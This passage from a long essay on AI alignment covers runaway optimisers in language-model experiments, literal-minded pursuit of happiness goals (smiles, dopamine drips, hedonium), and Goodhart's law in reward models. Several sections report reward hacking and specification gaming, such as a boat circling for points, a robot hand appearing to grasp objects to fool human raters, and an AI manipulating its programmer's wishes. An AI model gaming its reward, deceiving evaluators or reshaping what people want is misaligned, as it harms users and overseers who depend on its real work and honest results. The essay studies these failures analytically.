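The best-fitting explanation is that the models were copying their own recent replies. Language models are very good at continuing sequences such as 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The potato harvest of 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 also fits, although nothing was being maximised there. The abstract of what appears to be a later version of *BioBlue* favours this explanation, but leaves open why the failures occur only when there are several goals. This gap matters because the models also saw their own past replies in the task with a single level, and usually managed it well.

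Readers' published criticism has been fairly mild. One objected to the original name for the failures, "utility monster", which philosophers use for an imaginary being that gets more benefit from each resource than anyone else. Pihlakas changed it to "runaway optimiser". Another reader called the results important if the methods supported the interpretation, and asked for the exact prompts. The paper now includes them. They tell the model to "optimise for the best rewards", which makes them a questionable test of whether it will restrain itself, but that instruction hardly explains why it would ignore a penalty of 110,000 points.

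Other experiments suggest the problem isn't confined to these tasks. Pihlakas and colleagues point to *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some, and the failures showed no clear link to running out of room for the history. In slot-machine experiments from the same year, Seungpil Lee and colleagues found that models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own bets and target amounts, and a target is a weak limit if the player can change it. Thomas Schmied and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models tend to favour actions that appear often in their history, and that further training on the models' own reasoning improved their decisions. These findings support the copying explanation and suggest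 that developers can reduce the problem.

*Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes experiments that could settle much of this. Pihlakas describes the models as "occasionally" flipping into single-minded behaviour, a more cautious word than the paper's "reliably", and plans to count the flips automatically. He would also try reminding the models of the rules, or returning them to an earlier point in the task when they go wrong.

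Pihlakas's most useful proposal is to hide the history from the model. The current levels are enough to choose a good action in these tasks, and without the history the model has no earlier replies to copy. If it then stopped adding to a level that was already 300 units too high, copying was probably the cause. Pihlakas also considers the more worrying possibility that a model detects the excess and adds to it anyway.

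## Maximising human happiness or well-being

A machine that took over the world to compute pi would harm people through everything it took from them, but it would produce real digits of pi. Human happiness has no exact definition, though it seems a safer goal because the machine has to keep people around and pay attention to how they are doing. Designers therefore have to give the machine a substitute to maximise, such as smiles, brain activity or survey answers. A powerful machine might then get a perfect score without making anyone happy in the sense its designers meant.

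### Learning from smiles

The standard example began as a serious proposal. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, didn't trust laws like Isaac Asimov's to restrain intelligent machines. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested giving machines unconditional love for all humans instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into more complex machines as the basis of their values, so that people's happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour and their unhappiness discouraged it. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness, and to value people's health and wealth.

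Hibbard himself recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people score 8 out of 10 and one scores 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 when the tenth person dies. He preferred the model of a mother, who values each of her children and puts her effort where they need it.

Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute that Muehlhauser and Soares later ran, thought the design was a trap because it would appear to work until the AI could replace people with mannequins. In a mailing-list message of May 2003, which Hibbard (2003) quoted in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a goal. In a later book chapter, he changed the mannequins to molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy. Their advantage is that the AI could make so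 many of them. If each one took 100,000 atoms, a gram of carbon would make about 500 quadrillion, or some 60 million for every person alive.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this story requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face. In a message that June, he wrote that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and "will certainly not be fooled".

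Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Magical Categories* that telling two pictures apart is easier than knowing which of them counts as a smile, and that training examples can't settle the second question. There are 16 possible black-and-white images of four pixels, and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. After someone has labelled ten of the images, 64 of those ways still fit the labels. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible images has nearly 20,000 digits, so a million labels cover almost none of them. How the machine classifies the rest depends on how it generalises, and it may not generalise as its makers would.

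Yudkowsky illustrated this with an old story, possibly untrue, about a US Army project to detect camouflaged tanks. A neural network correctly classified 100 photographs it had never seen, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. New technology also creates cases that no earlier example covers. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't help a machine decide whether switching off life support is murder.

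He also argued that a machine with exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile would still be dangerous. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was strong enough, it could fix real human faces in a permanent smile and copy them. Better recognition would make the machine's smiles more lifelike without making anybody happier. This argument has therefore aged better than the one about classification, since current AI systems have little trouble telling a smiley from a happy person.

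In 2004 Hibbard proposed that people's expressions of agreement should shape the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say yes. In a 2006 exchange, a critic suggested that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard pointed to the distinction psychologists make between hedonic happiness, which is pleasure, and eudaimonic happiness, which is closer to living well and developing one's abilities. The distinction is sensible, but the machine would still need some way to detect the eudaimonic kind, and a powerful machine might find a way to fool that detector too.

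### The option nobody thought of

Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* defines the general problem behind the smiles example. Designers choose an objective, U, because the highest-scoring option they can think of is also good by their own standard, V. An unforeseen maximum is an option they didn't think of that is available to the machine, scores higher on U, and is much worse by V.

The table applies this to a machine that counts smiles. The figure for improving people's lives is only a guess.

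| What the machine could do | Smiles at any one moment | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Amuse its ten programmers | 10 | A screen |
| Improve everyone's life | 2 billion | Decades of good work |
| Paralyse every face in a grin | 8 billion | A drug or surgery |
| Make smileys from a gram of carbon | 500 quadrillion | Molecular engineering |

Designers who expected a machine to make people smile only by telling jokes and improving their lives would see nothing wrong with measuring its success by counting smiles. Tests would not reveal a problem either if the machine could act only through a screen at the time.

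People can easily miss such an option even in their own field. At a conference in 2009, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing what it senses, measured by how much it shortens its description of the data. He thought this would lead it to do science and make art, since both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would make larger gains by building a device that encrypted a long string of ones and then revealed the key. A billion encrypted digits look like noise, so the AI couldn't compress them until it had the key. It could then describe them all in a few lines, gaining almost a billion digits without doing any science or making any art.

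Yudkowsky suspects that people overlook these options because they search for plans they would like, and encrypting strings of ones is dull and strange. If someone notices a bad option and bans it, the ban may not help much, since the machine's next-best option will often be similar.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine satisfies the words of its goal in a way that violates what its programmers intended. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) recounts two of his examples. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a grin, and one told to make them happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Few people would prefer the second outcome, even though happiness is much closer than smiling to what they want.

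### Pleasure, desires, a list of goods, or less suffering

Perhaps a better account of well-being would avoid this. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test several accounts with a thought experiment. A genie announces that it will return in fifty years, collect a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe for ever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. In one version, the golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie has superpower, which lets it reshape reality and use efficient methods that nobody expected. It is also literal, so it recognises only precise specifications and has no common sense to fill in the rest.

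The philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that morality is about maximising pleasure. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, later philosophers noticed that this seems to recommend kidnapping people and electrically stimulating their brains. Alexander writes that most of Bentham's successors had the common sense to drop the idea, but he thinks a superintelligence without common sense would carry it out.

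Muehlhauser and Helm cite one neuroscientific account in which pleasure is a "gloss" that small regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine could apply the gloss to everything people feel. It could also rewire their brains to get the most pleasure from one experience that is easy to provide, such as lying still on the ground. If the objective counts pleasure in any mind, the machine does not need human minds in particular, and might fill space with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each replaying its best possible experience.

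Maximising total pleasure would favour tiny minds over people. Suppose the resources that keep one person at a pleasure level of 8 could instead run a million small minds at a level of 1. Total pleasure would rise 125,000-fold. Maximising average pleasure would remove this incentive, since the average would fall from 8 to 1, but it would bring back the problem of unhappy people that Hibbard describes. Muehlhauser and Helm take most people's dislike of such worlds as evidence that pleasure isn't the only thing they value, though a convinced hedonist could reply that the dislike is mistaken.

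A machine told to satisfy people's desires could change those desires to ones that are easier to satisfy, although the goal sounds more respectful because each person decides what counts. Muehlhauser and Helm count a desire as satisfied only if what the person wants really happens, so the machine can't succeed by deceiving people. If two players both want to win the same chess match, it can satisfy at most one of them. But if it rewires both to want only to lie on the ground, it can satisfy both, with much less effort than building a utopia. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned against an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". Even one person's desires can conflict, since people often choose differently when someone describes the same options differently.

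An obvious fix is to count only the desires people have now, before any machine has altered their brains. Alexander thinks this might work, but the rule could have a flaw too subtle for people to notice, and it would be hard to turn into code. If it worked, it would also give enormous power to whoever's desires the machine followed. Muehlhauser and Helm object that relying on present desires would stop moral progress when someone switched the machine on. They favour something like coherent extrapolated volition, the improved version of people's wishes that Bostrom considered too hard to code. They admit that nobody knows which method to use, whose values to start from, or how far the results would agree.

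Other philosophers think a good life contains several goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement as well as pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm don't test this view, but the theories they leave for readers to try include perfectionism, a related view on which a good life develops human abilities.

Much depends on how the machine combines the goods. Suppose it has 40 units of resources for each person, and a point of pleasure takes one unit while a point of knowledge, friendship or achievement takes five. If the machine adds up the points, it puts all 40 units into pleasure and ends up with the electrodes again. If it multiplies them, a life with no friendship scores zero however pleasant it is. The highest score then comes from putting ten units into each good, which gives 10 points of pleasure and 2 of each of the others.

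Multiplying therefore rules out the crudest results, which makes a list seem the best of these options, but each good still needs its own measure. If friendship means hours spent with someone who likes you, the machine could manufacture companions who never leave. It could also sacrifice anything missing from the list, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. If the list left out variety, everyone might live the same excellent day again and again, and if it also left out freedom, nobody could refuse.

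The seemingly more modest goal of reducing suffering has an end point, zero, which the machine could reach by painlessly killing everyone. The philosopher R. N. Smart made this objection in 1958 with a human ruler in place of the machine. The ruler has a weapon that would destroy humanity instantly and painlessly, and anyone who thought that only minimising suffering mattered would have to say that the ruler ought to use it. By that standard, ending 99.9% of the world's suffering would still be worse than killing everyone. If the designers forbade killing, the machine could prevent all births and wait about a century for everyone alive to die.

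Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they can't show that every moral theory would fail. Their argument also depends heavily on the genie taking wishes literally. An equally powerful genie that took wishes as people meant them would be very welcome, and several critics have doubted that anything so intelligent could be so literal-minded.

### Wouldn't it know what people meant?

Loosemore (2014) put this objection most forcefully in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny, an example he took from an article by Gary Marcus, is an AI programmed to maximise human pleasure that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore pointed out that most people would question the sanity of a person who seriously suggested something like this, and he found it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it makes the same suggestion.

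Loosemore argued that any capable AI would know it can make mistakes, because its abstract concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its reasoning short when time runs out. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan resulted from such a mistake, it could carry on only by treating its conclusions as certain while knowing that they aren't. Loosemore called this assumption of certainty the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and thought that no coherent intelligence could accept the contradiction. In his view, what Muehlhauser and Helm call literalness is the same doctrine.

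He blamed an outdated picture of AI, in which a logic engine works through explicit statements and maximises a score. He expected real intelligence to work more like a brain, with many simple parts settling into a state that roughly satisfies a large number of weak constraints at once. He noted that about seven billion humans were working examples of that design, while the logical design had none. His guess about the technology was good, since language models are neural networks and nobody writes their goals as logical statements. He also claimed that even a badly designed logical machine would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself to be safe. In a later version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that it would become "(probably) safer".

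But the nanny's reasoning may be sound. If its objective is to maximise the amount of dopamine in human brains, the drip may be the best plan, even if the nanny believes everything its programmers tell it about what they intended. Doubts about its own reasoning would only make it check more carefully that the drip works.

Loosemore has a better point about machines that check with their programmers. Yudkowsky had called checking an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult them before acting would rewire them first. He is right if the machine can't act without consulting them, but Yudkowsky's worry stands if consulting is just another way for the machine to raise its score.

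Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. He granted that a superintelligence would know what people meant, perhaps better than they did, but argued that it would act on this knowledge only if its goals already gave it a reason to. Programmers could try telling it to do what they mean, but they would then have to write code that made a machine follow meanings, which might be as hard as writing down human values. They would also have to do this while the machine was still too limited to help, because nobody can ask a superintelligence how to write the program it grows from.

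### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) thought that the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its premises are that superintelligent AI would be beyond human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They held that the first premise concerns general intelligence, meaning ability in every domain that matters, while the second concerns only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has. A machine with general intelligence could also reason about ethics, and might conclude that its goal was bad. They asked why a superintelligent player of the board game Go that can work out that it can't win while switched off would not go on to work out that killing everyone is bad.

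Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine can consider the idea but would judge it by its current goal, much as Muehlhauser had told Goertzel. A machine whose goal is to win at Go would judge killing everyone to be neither good nor bad in itself. If "bad" means something else, such as reducing the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and still pursue its goal. Häggström expects a machine to change its goal only in special cases, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy all of a paperclip maximiser's paperclips unless it adopts a new goal.

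Häggström admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. The defence would fail if there were an objectively true morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then be compelled to obey. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but doesn't give it a probability of zero.

A superintelligence that reasoned its way to ethics could do much the same thing as a literal-minded machine told to maximise pleasure. If the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence that obeyed it would convert as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. That would include human brains, which are nowhere near the optimum. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggested compromise of leaving people the Milky Way and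 turning almost everything else within reach into hedonium.

### Goals too vague to follow literally

The philosopher Steve Petersen offered another reason for hope. He argued that nobody can specify a complicated goal in full, and that even "maximise paperclips" leaves many questions open. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody will ever use because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. The machine has to settle such questions, and Petersen thinks it would look for the answers that fit best with its other beliefs and goals.

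Petersen then argued that this search would lead it towards ethics. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so a superintelligence would see no sharp line between itself and a successor carrying on the same project. By the same reasoning, it would see itself as carrying on its designers' project. Their reasons for wanting paperclips would therefore help to determine what counts as a paperclip. It would make useful paperclips, and these are useful only if there are people with paper. The designers' aims are also connected to other people's, so the machine would try to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

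Petersen gave about a 30% chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical. That may be too high. His conclusion lists five claims that he finds in Bostrom and a sixth of his own, and for all six to hold with a probability of 30%, each would have to be about 82% likely given the ones before it. The step from successors back to designers looks weakest. A machine could care about its successors because they will carry out its goal, without caring about whoever gave it the goal.

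Petersen also conceded that his argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to specify completely, such as making paperclips of a given alloy, shape and size. This exception may be larger than he thought. The word "happiness" is vague, but Hibbard's trained detector would give a definite score to any image, including a molecular smiley. A machine maximising that score would never find a gap in its goal that it had to fill by considering its designers' reasons. The argument works much better for a machine that receives its goal in words and treats them as an attempt to express what its designers meant.

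### What language models changed

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, observed that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally did what he meant rather than what he literally asked, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He concluded that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should probably see making AI safe as easier than they once did.

Much of the dispute concerned what the old arguments had been about. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes someone using a wish-granting machine to get their mother away from the centre of a burning building, and the machine throws her out. The machine has a button for users who regret a wish, and it tries to bring about futures in which nobody presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them, which counts as a very good result because the button stays unpressed.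 Yudkowsky argued that a safe wish would have to include all the judgements the wisher would make about the outcome. Barnett thought GPT-4 could already supply many of these judgements on request, and he didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at jobs like filling Soares's cauldron.

Barnett argued that if a model's answers openly identify which outcomes are good, they give designers something they could build into another system as its objective. A machine's understanding of human values is not enough for this, because the machine might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone had expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of them.

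Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought it was hard to shape what the machine prefers, and that the complexity of human wishes makes this harder because there is more to instil. One commenter compared Barnett's idea to dialling a random number and asking whoever answers what is good, which also takes very little code but solves nothing. Another commenter responded that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can be part of the system's own thinking.

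Others questioned the distinction between predicting preferences and having them. One asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicted what people want. Vojta Kovarik thought that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the harder problem was making powerful models care robustly, even in new situations and under much stronger optimisation.

Barnett seems right about the narrower question. Bensinger's reply in 2013 depended partly on how hard it would be to make a machine follow meanings before it became dangerous, and developers have since done this with models much weaker than a superintelligence. Yudkowsky saw a small reason for hope in the possibility that language models would become central to advanced AI, though he thought the opacity of neural networks was a much bigger reason for concern. But using a model's judgement as another system's objective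 would bring back part of the old problem, because a maximiser would look for the outcome that the model rated highest, which might not be the best one.

Companies have mostly used this ability differently, by asking models to follow people's intentions directly. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. The core of that document, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), was a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. OpenAI also said it intended to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that did users no good. A business might actually choose time on site as a stand-in for well-being, and it is about as easy as smiles to maximise without making anyone happier.

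In October 2026, OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the Model Spec. Such faithfulness is nearly the opposite of the Golem Genie's literalness. A model faithful to intent would treat a request for happiness as evidence of what the person wants, and the person presumably doesn't want to be made happy by electrodes.

An AI that tries to do what people want could still go wrong in the way Chalmers warned about, because it could change what they want to suit what it does. Alexander imagined telling an AI to cure cancer in the way its programmer wants, and thought the AI might manipulate the programmer into wanting something easier because that would be quicker. A language model can already try to do this through persuasion, without brain surgery. A model that aims to do what people want therefore also needs a reason not to manipulate them.

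Writing the document doesn't ensure that a model will follow it, either. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, Mowshowitz doubted that "do what I mean" would ultimately solve the problem, though he thought language models were good at it and that it helped.

The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful. Even small flaws in an AI's motives may be disastrous if it will pursue its own long-term goals with great power. But an AI built to follow instructions safely has less need for a perfect account of well-being. It mainly needs to reject options for going rogue, and the essay argues that this leaves much more room for error.

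A capable language model is therefore unlikely to misunderstand the word "happy" so badly that it puts someone on a dopamine drip. It might still cause harm it knew nobody wanted if its training had taught it to seek something else, such as a user's approval. And if someone asks an AI to make them happy but hasn't decided how much pleasure matters compared with friendship or achievement, understanding the word won't settle that question, so the AI would have to ask.

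## Pushing an approximate measure too far: reward models and Goodhart's law

Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally over-optimised a language model to write positive text. Whatever story it was given, the model steered the plot towards a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case as one of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the people working on them.

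The model's training score came from a reward model, a program that scores an AI's outputs. People rank sample texts from best to worst, the reward model learns to predict those rankings, and the language model then trains to score well on the predictions, without a person checking each answer. A reward model is a proxy, something measurable that matches what people want in ordinary cases, as smiles match happiness. The wedding parties are an example of Goodhart's law, because the score stopped being a good guide once it became the target.

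Christiano's explanation was that a weak judge of positive feeling is probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation however the story began. On this account, the reward model was right that weddings are happy, but its score didn't reward finishing the story the reader had started.

In several of the other anecdotes, a flawed score did no harm until a system found the flaw. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. An AI agent found a lagoon where it could circle for ever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

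In the dungeon game NetHack, earlier programs had often failed to reach a character called the Oracle. A stronger program surprised its designers by succeeding in 40% of attempts. It had learned to stay on the first level and eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Every monster then changed its appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, and the game's automatic check counted this as success. Earlier programs could have exploited the same flaw, but the designers suspected that those programs missed it because they explored less well.

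Greater skill can also lead a system away from a shortcut. OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft, and a glitch let them collect the reward for an item without making it. An agent that had learned from a broad range of human play exploited the glitch and never made a pickaxe. Another agent avoided the glitch after learning only from the opening minutes of human games, in which players make basic tools properly. Once an agent can make real tools, it can earn much more reward with them than with the glitch. Whether skill helps therefore depends on whether the intended behaviour or the shortcut earns more reward for a highly skilled agent.

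### Light and heavy tails

Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and each average zero. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

expected true value = proxy score × var(value) ÷ (var(value) + var(error)),

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. If the error's variance is four times as large, it is worth 2. Anyone who takes the scores at face value will be disappointed, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, however high it goes.

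This changes if huge errors are much more common than huge values. For example, suppose half of all answers are good and worth 1, and half are bad and worth −1. The table compares normal errors with errors from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme cases are much less rare. (It is Student's t with three degrees of freedom, and both kinds of error have a variance of 3.)

| Proxy score | Expected true value with normal errors | Expected true value with heavy-tailed errors |
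|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A score of 10 comes either from a good answer with an error of 9 or from a bad answer with an error of 11. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 9 is nearly 800 times as likely as an error of 11, so the answer is almost certainly good. If errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 9 is only about twice as likely. At a score of 100, heavy-tailed errors make good and bad answers almost equally likely, and the expected value is nearly back to the average.

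The heavy-tailed proxy is the better guide at scores of 1 and 2, so someone who compared the two proxies on ordinary answers would pick the one that later fails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

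In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask how heavy tails would affect a common safeguard, which is to penalise a language model for moving too far from the model it started as. Developers measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the trained model's answers, the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. The divergence is zero for an unchanged model and is measured in nats.

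Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose one in a billion of the starting model's answers scores above 1,000, and one in a billion billion scores above a million. A model that gives an answer scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives an answer scoring above a million once in 100,000 cases, it gets the same gain with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. The penalty for this change is tiny, and the other 99,999 answers are no better than before.

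"Catastrophic" is a strong word here, since it means only that the trained model is no more useful than the one it started from. Kwa and colleagues also note that training may not find such a model, because other models score highly too. Capping the score would remove the problem but can introduce other errors. For example, a share-trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

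If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, then in theory true value rises without limit as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings with extremely high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search everything, but on this evidence more optimisation should have kept helping.

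### The curves of 2022

An earlier experiment had already found that true quality doesn't keep rising as a model is trained against a proxy, an approximate measure of that quality. Collecting enough human ratings to track the change would have been too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, which served as the proxies, learned from those labels. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score as often as they liked.

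They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Like a quantiliser, this can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score, R, closely followed

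R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula from data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

This example uses a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which determines the number of answers, n, needed to reach each distance.

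| Distance d | Answers to choose from, roughly | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. Beyond that, the chosen answer is worse than one picked at random. The proxy score keeps rising, so anyone watching only that score would think the answers were still improving.

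Nobody is likely to generate 200 billion answers to one question, so best-of-n sampling is fairly safe in practice. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Its curve is gentler, with the gain disappearing at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also covered far more KL distance for a given improvement, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, a criticism similar to one made of Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation in bits.

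With larger reward models, the gold score declined more slowly. Reward models of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Surprisingly, a language model of 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one of 1.2 billion, with almost the same gap between its proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are thin evidence, but they suggest that in this setting the danger depended on the amount of optimisation and the quality of the reward model, not on the size of the language model.

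The KL penalty didn't help much either. At a given distance from the starting model, runs with the penalty had gold scores no higher than runs without it, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Why quality fell

If the proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, the formula with the variances would apply and the gold score could not have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training examples. The reward model would learn to give longer answers higher scores, and a language model trained against it would keep writing longer answers well after the extra length stopped helping.

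Kwa and colleagues' theory offers a compatible explanation. Their reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of true value. In the length example they aren't, since the reward model most overrates answers that have become too long. When errors depend on value, optimisation can fail even if the errors have light tails. In one of their examples, value follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the proxy makes errors only on middling answers, whose value lies between −1 and 1. If those errors have a variance of 4, nearly all the very highest scores go to middling answers rather than outstanding ones.

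Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, seem to disagree. They find that when the goal and the discrepancy are both light-tailed, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. They also construct a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimisation does occur. The two papers probably deal with different kinds of dependence, because the example with middling answers is simple enough to check by hand. Neither paper can provide a way to tell in advance which kind a new reward model has.

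One remedy is to update the proxy by collecting fresh human feedback and training a new reward model at regular intervals. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, k rounds would increase the final gain by b d log k. Their formula implies that the peak moves k times as far away, so four rounds would let the model go four times as far before its quality began to fall. They hadn't tested this result, and they expect it to break down if the rounds become too short.

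The gold model is also right by definition, whereas real developers rely on people, who make mistakes that a system can learn to exploit. In one anecdote collected by Dharna and colleagues, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues. Because the human judgement was itself the proxy, showing the same clips to more people would not have helped.

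### What later work added

The models of 2022 were small and weak by today's standards, but the same pattern has appeared in newer methods. Some of these train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. It also finds that correcting for length, the most obvious flaw, did not prevent over-optimisation and might have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (April 2026), a survey, finds the problem in reinforcement learning, the direct methods and selection among finished answers.

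Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, take up a question that Gao and colleagues had left open, which is how the best achievable quality depends on the amount of human feedback. In their model, an answer's true reward is a random draw from a normal distribution, and the system has to pick a good answer using M comparisons and a KL budget of K. They prove that the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

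√(the smaller of log M and K).

The square root of K matches the early part of the 2022 curves, while the other term is new. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model can't bring any more improvement, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best. Further optimisation just exploits the reward model's mistakes.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimisation. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were accurate, and about 95% or 96% when a third of them had been randomly reversed. The evidence for the exact form is weaker than those figures suggest, because plain log M fitted about equally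 well for the smallest proxy and the square root was clearly better only for the larger ones.

Either way, more data helps only a little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human judges or with a language model trained against the proxy. Their result still usefully complements Marklund and colleagues' theorem about information: what people have told a system about their preferences limits how much optimisation can do for them.

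### From worse answers to extinction

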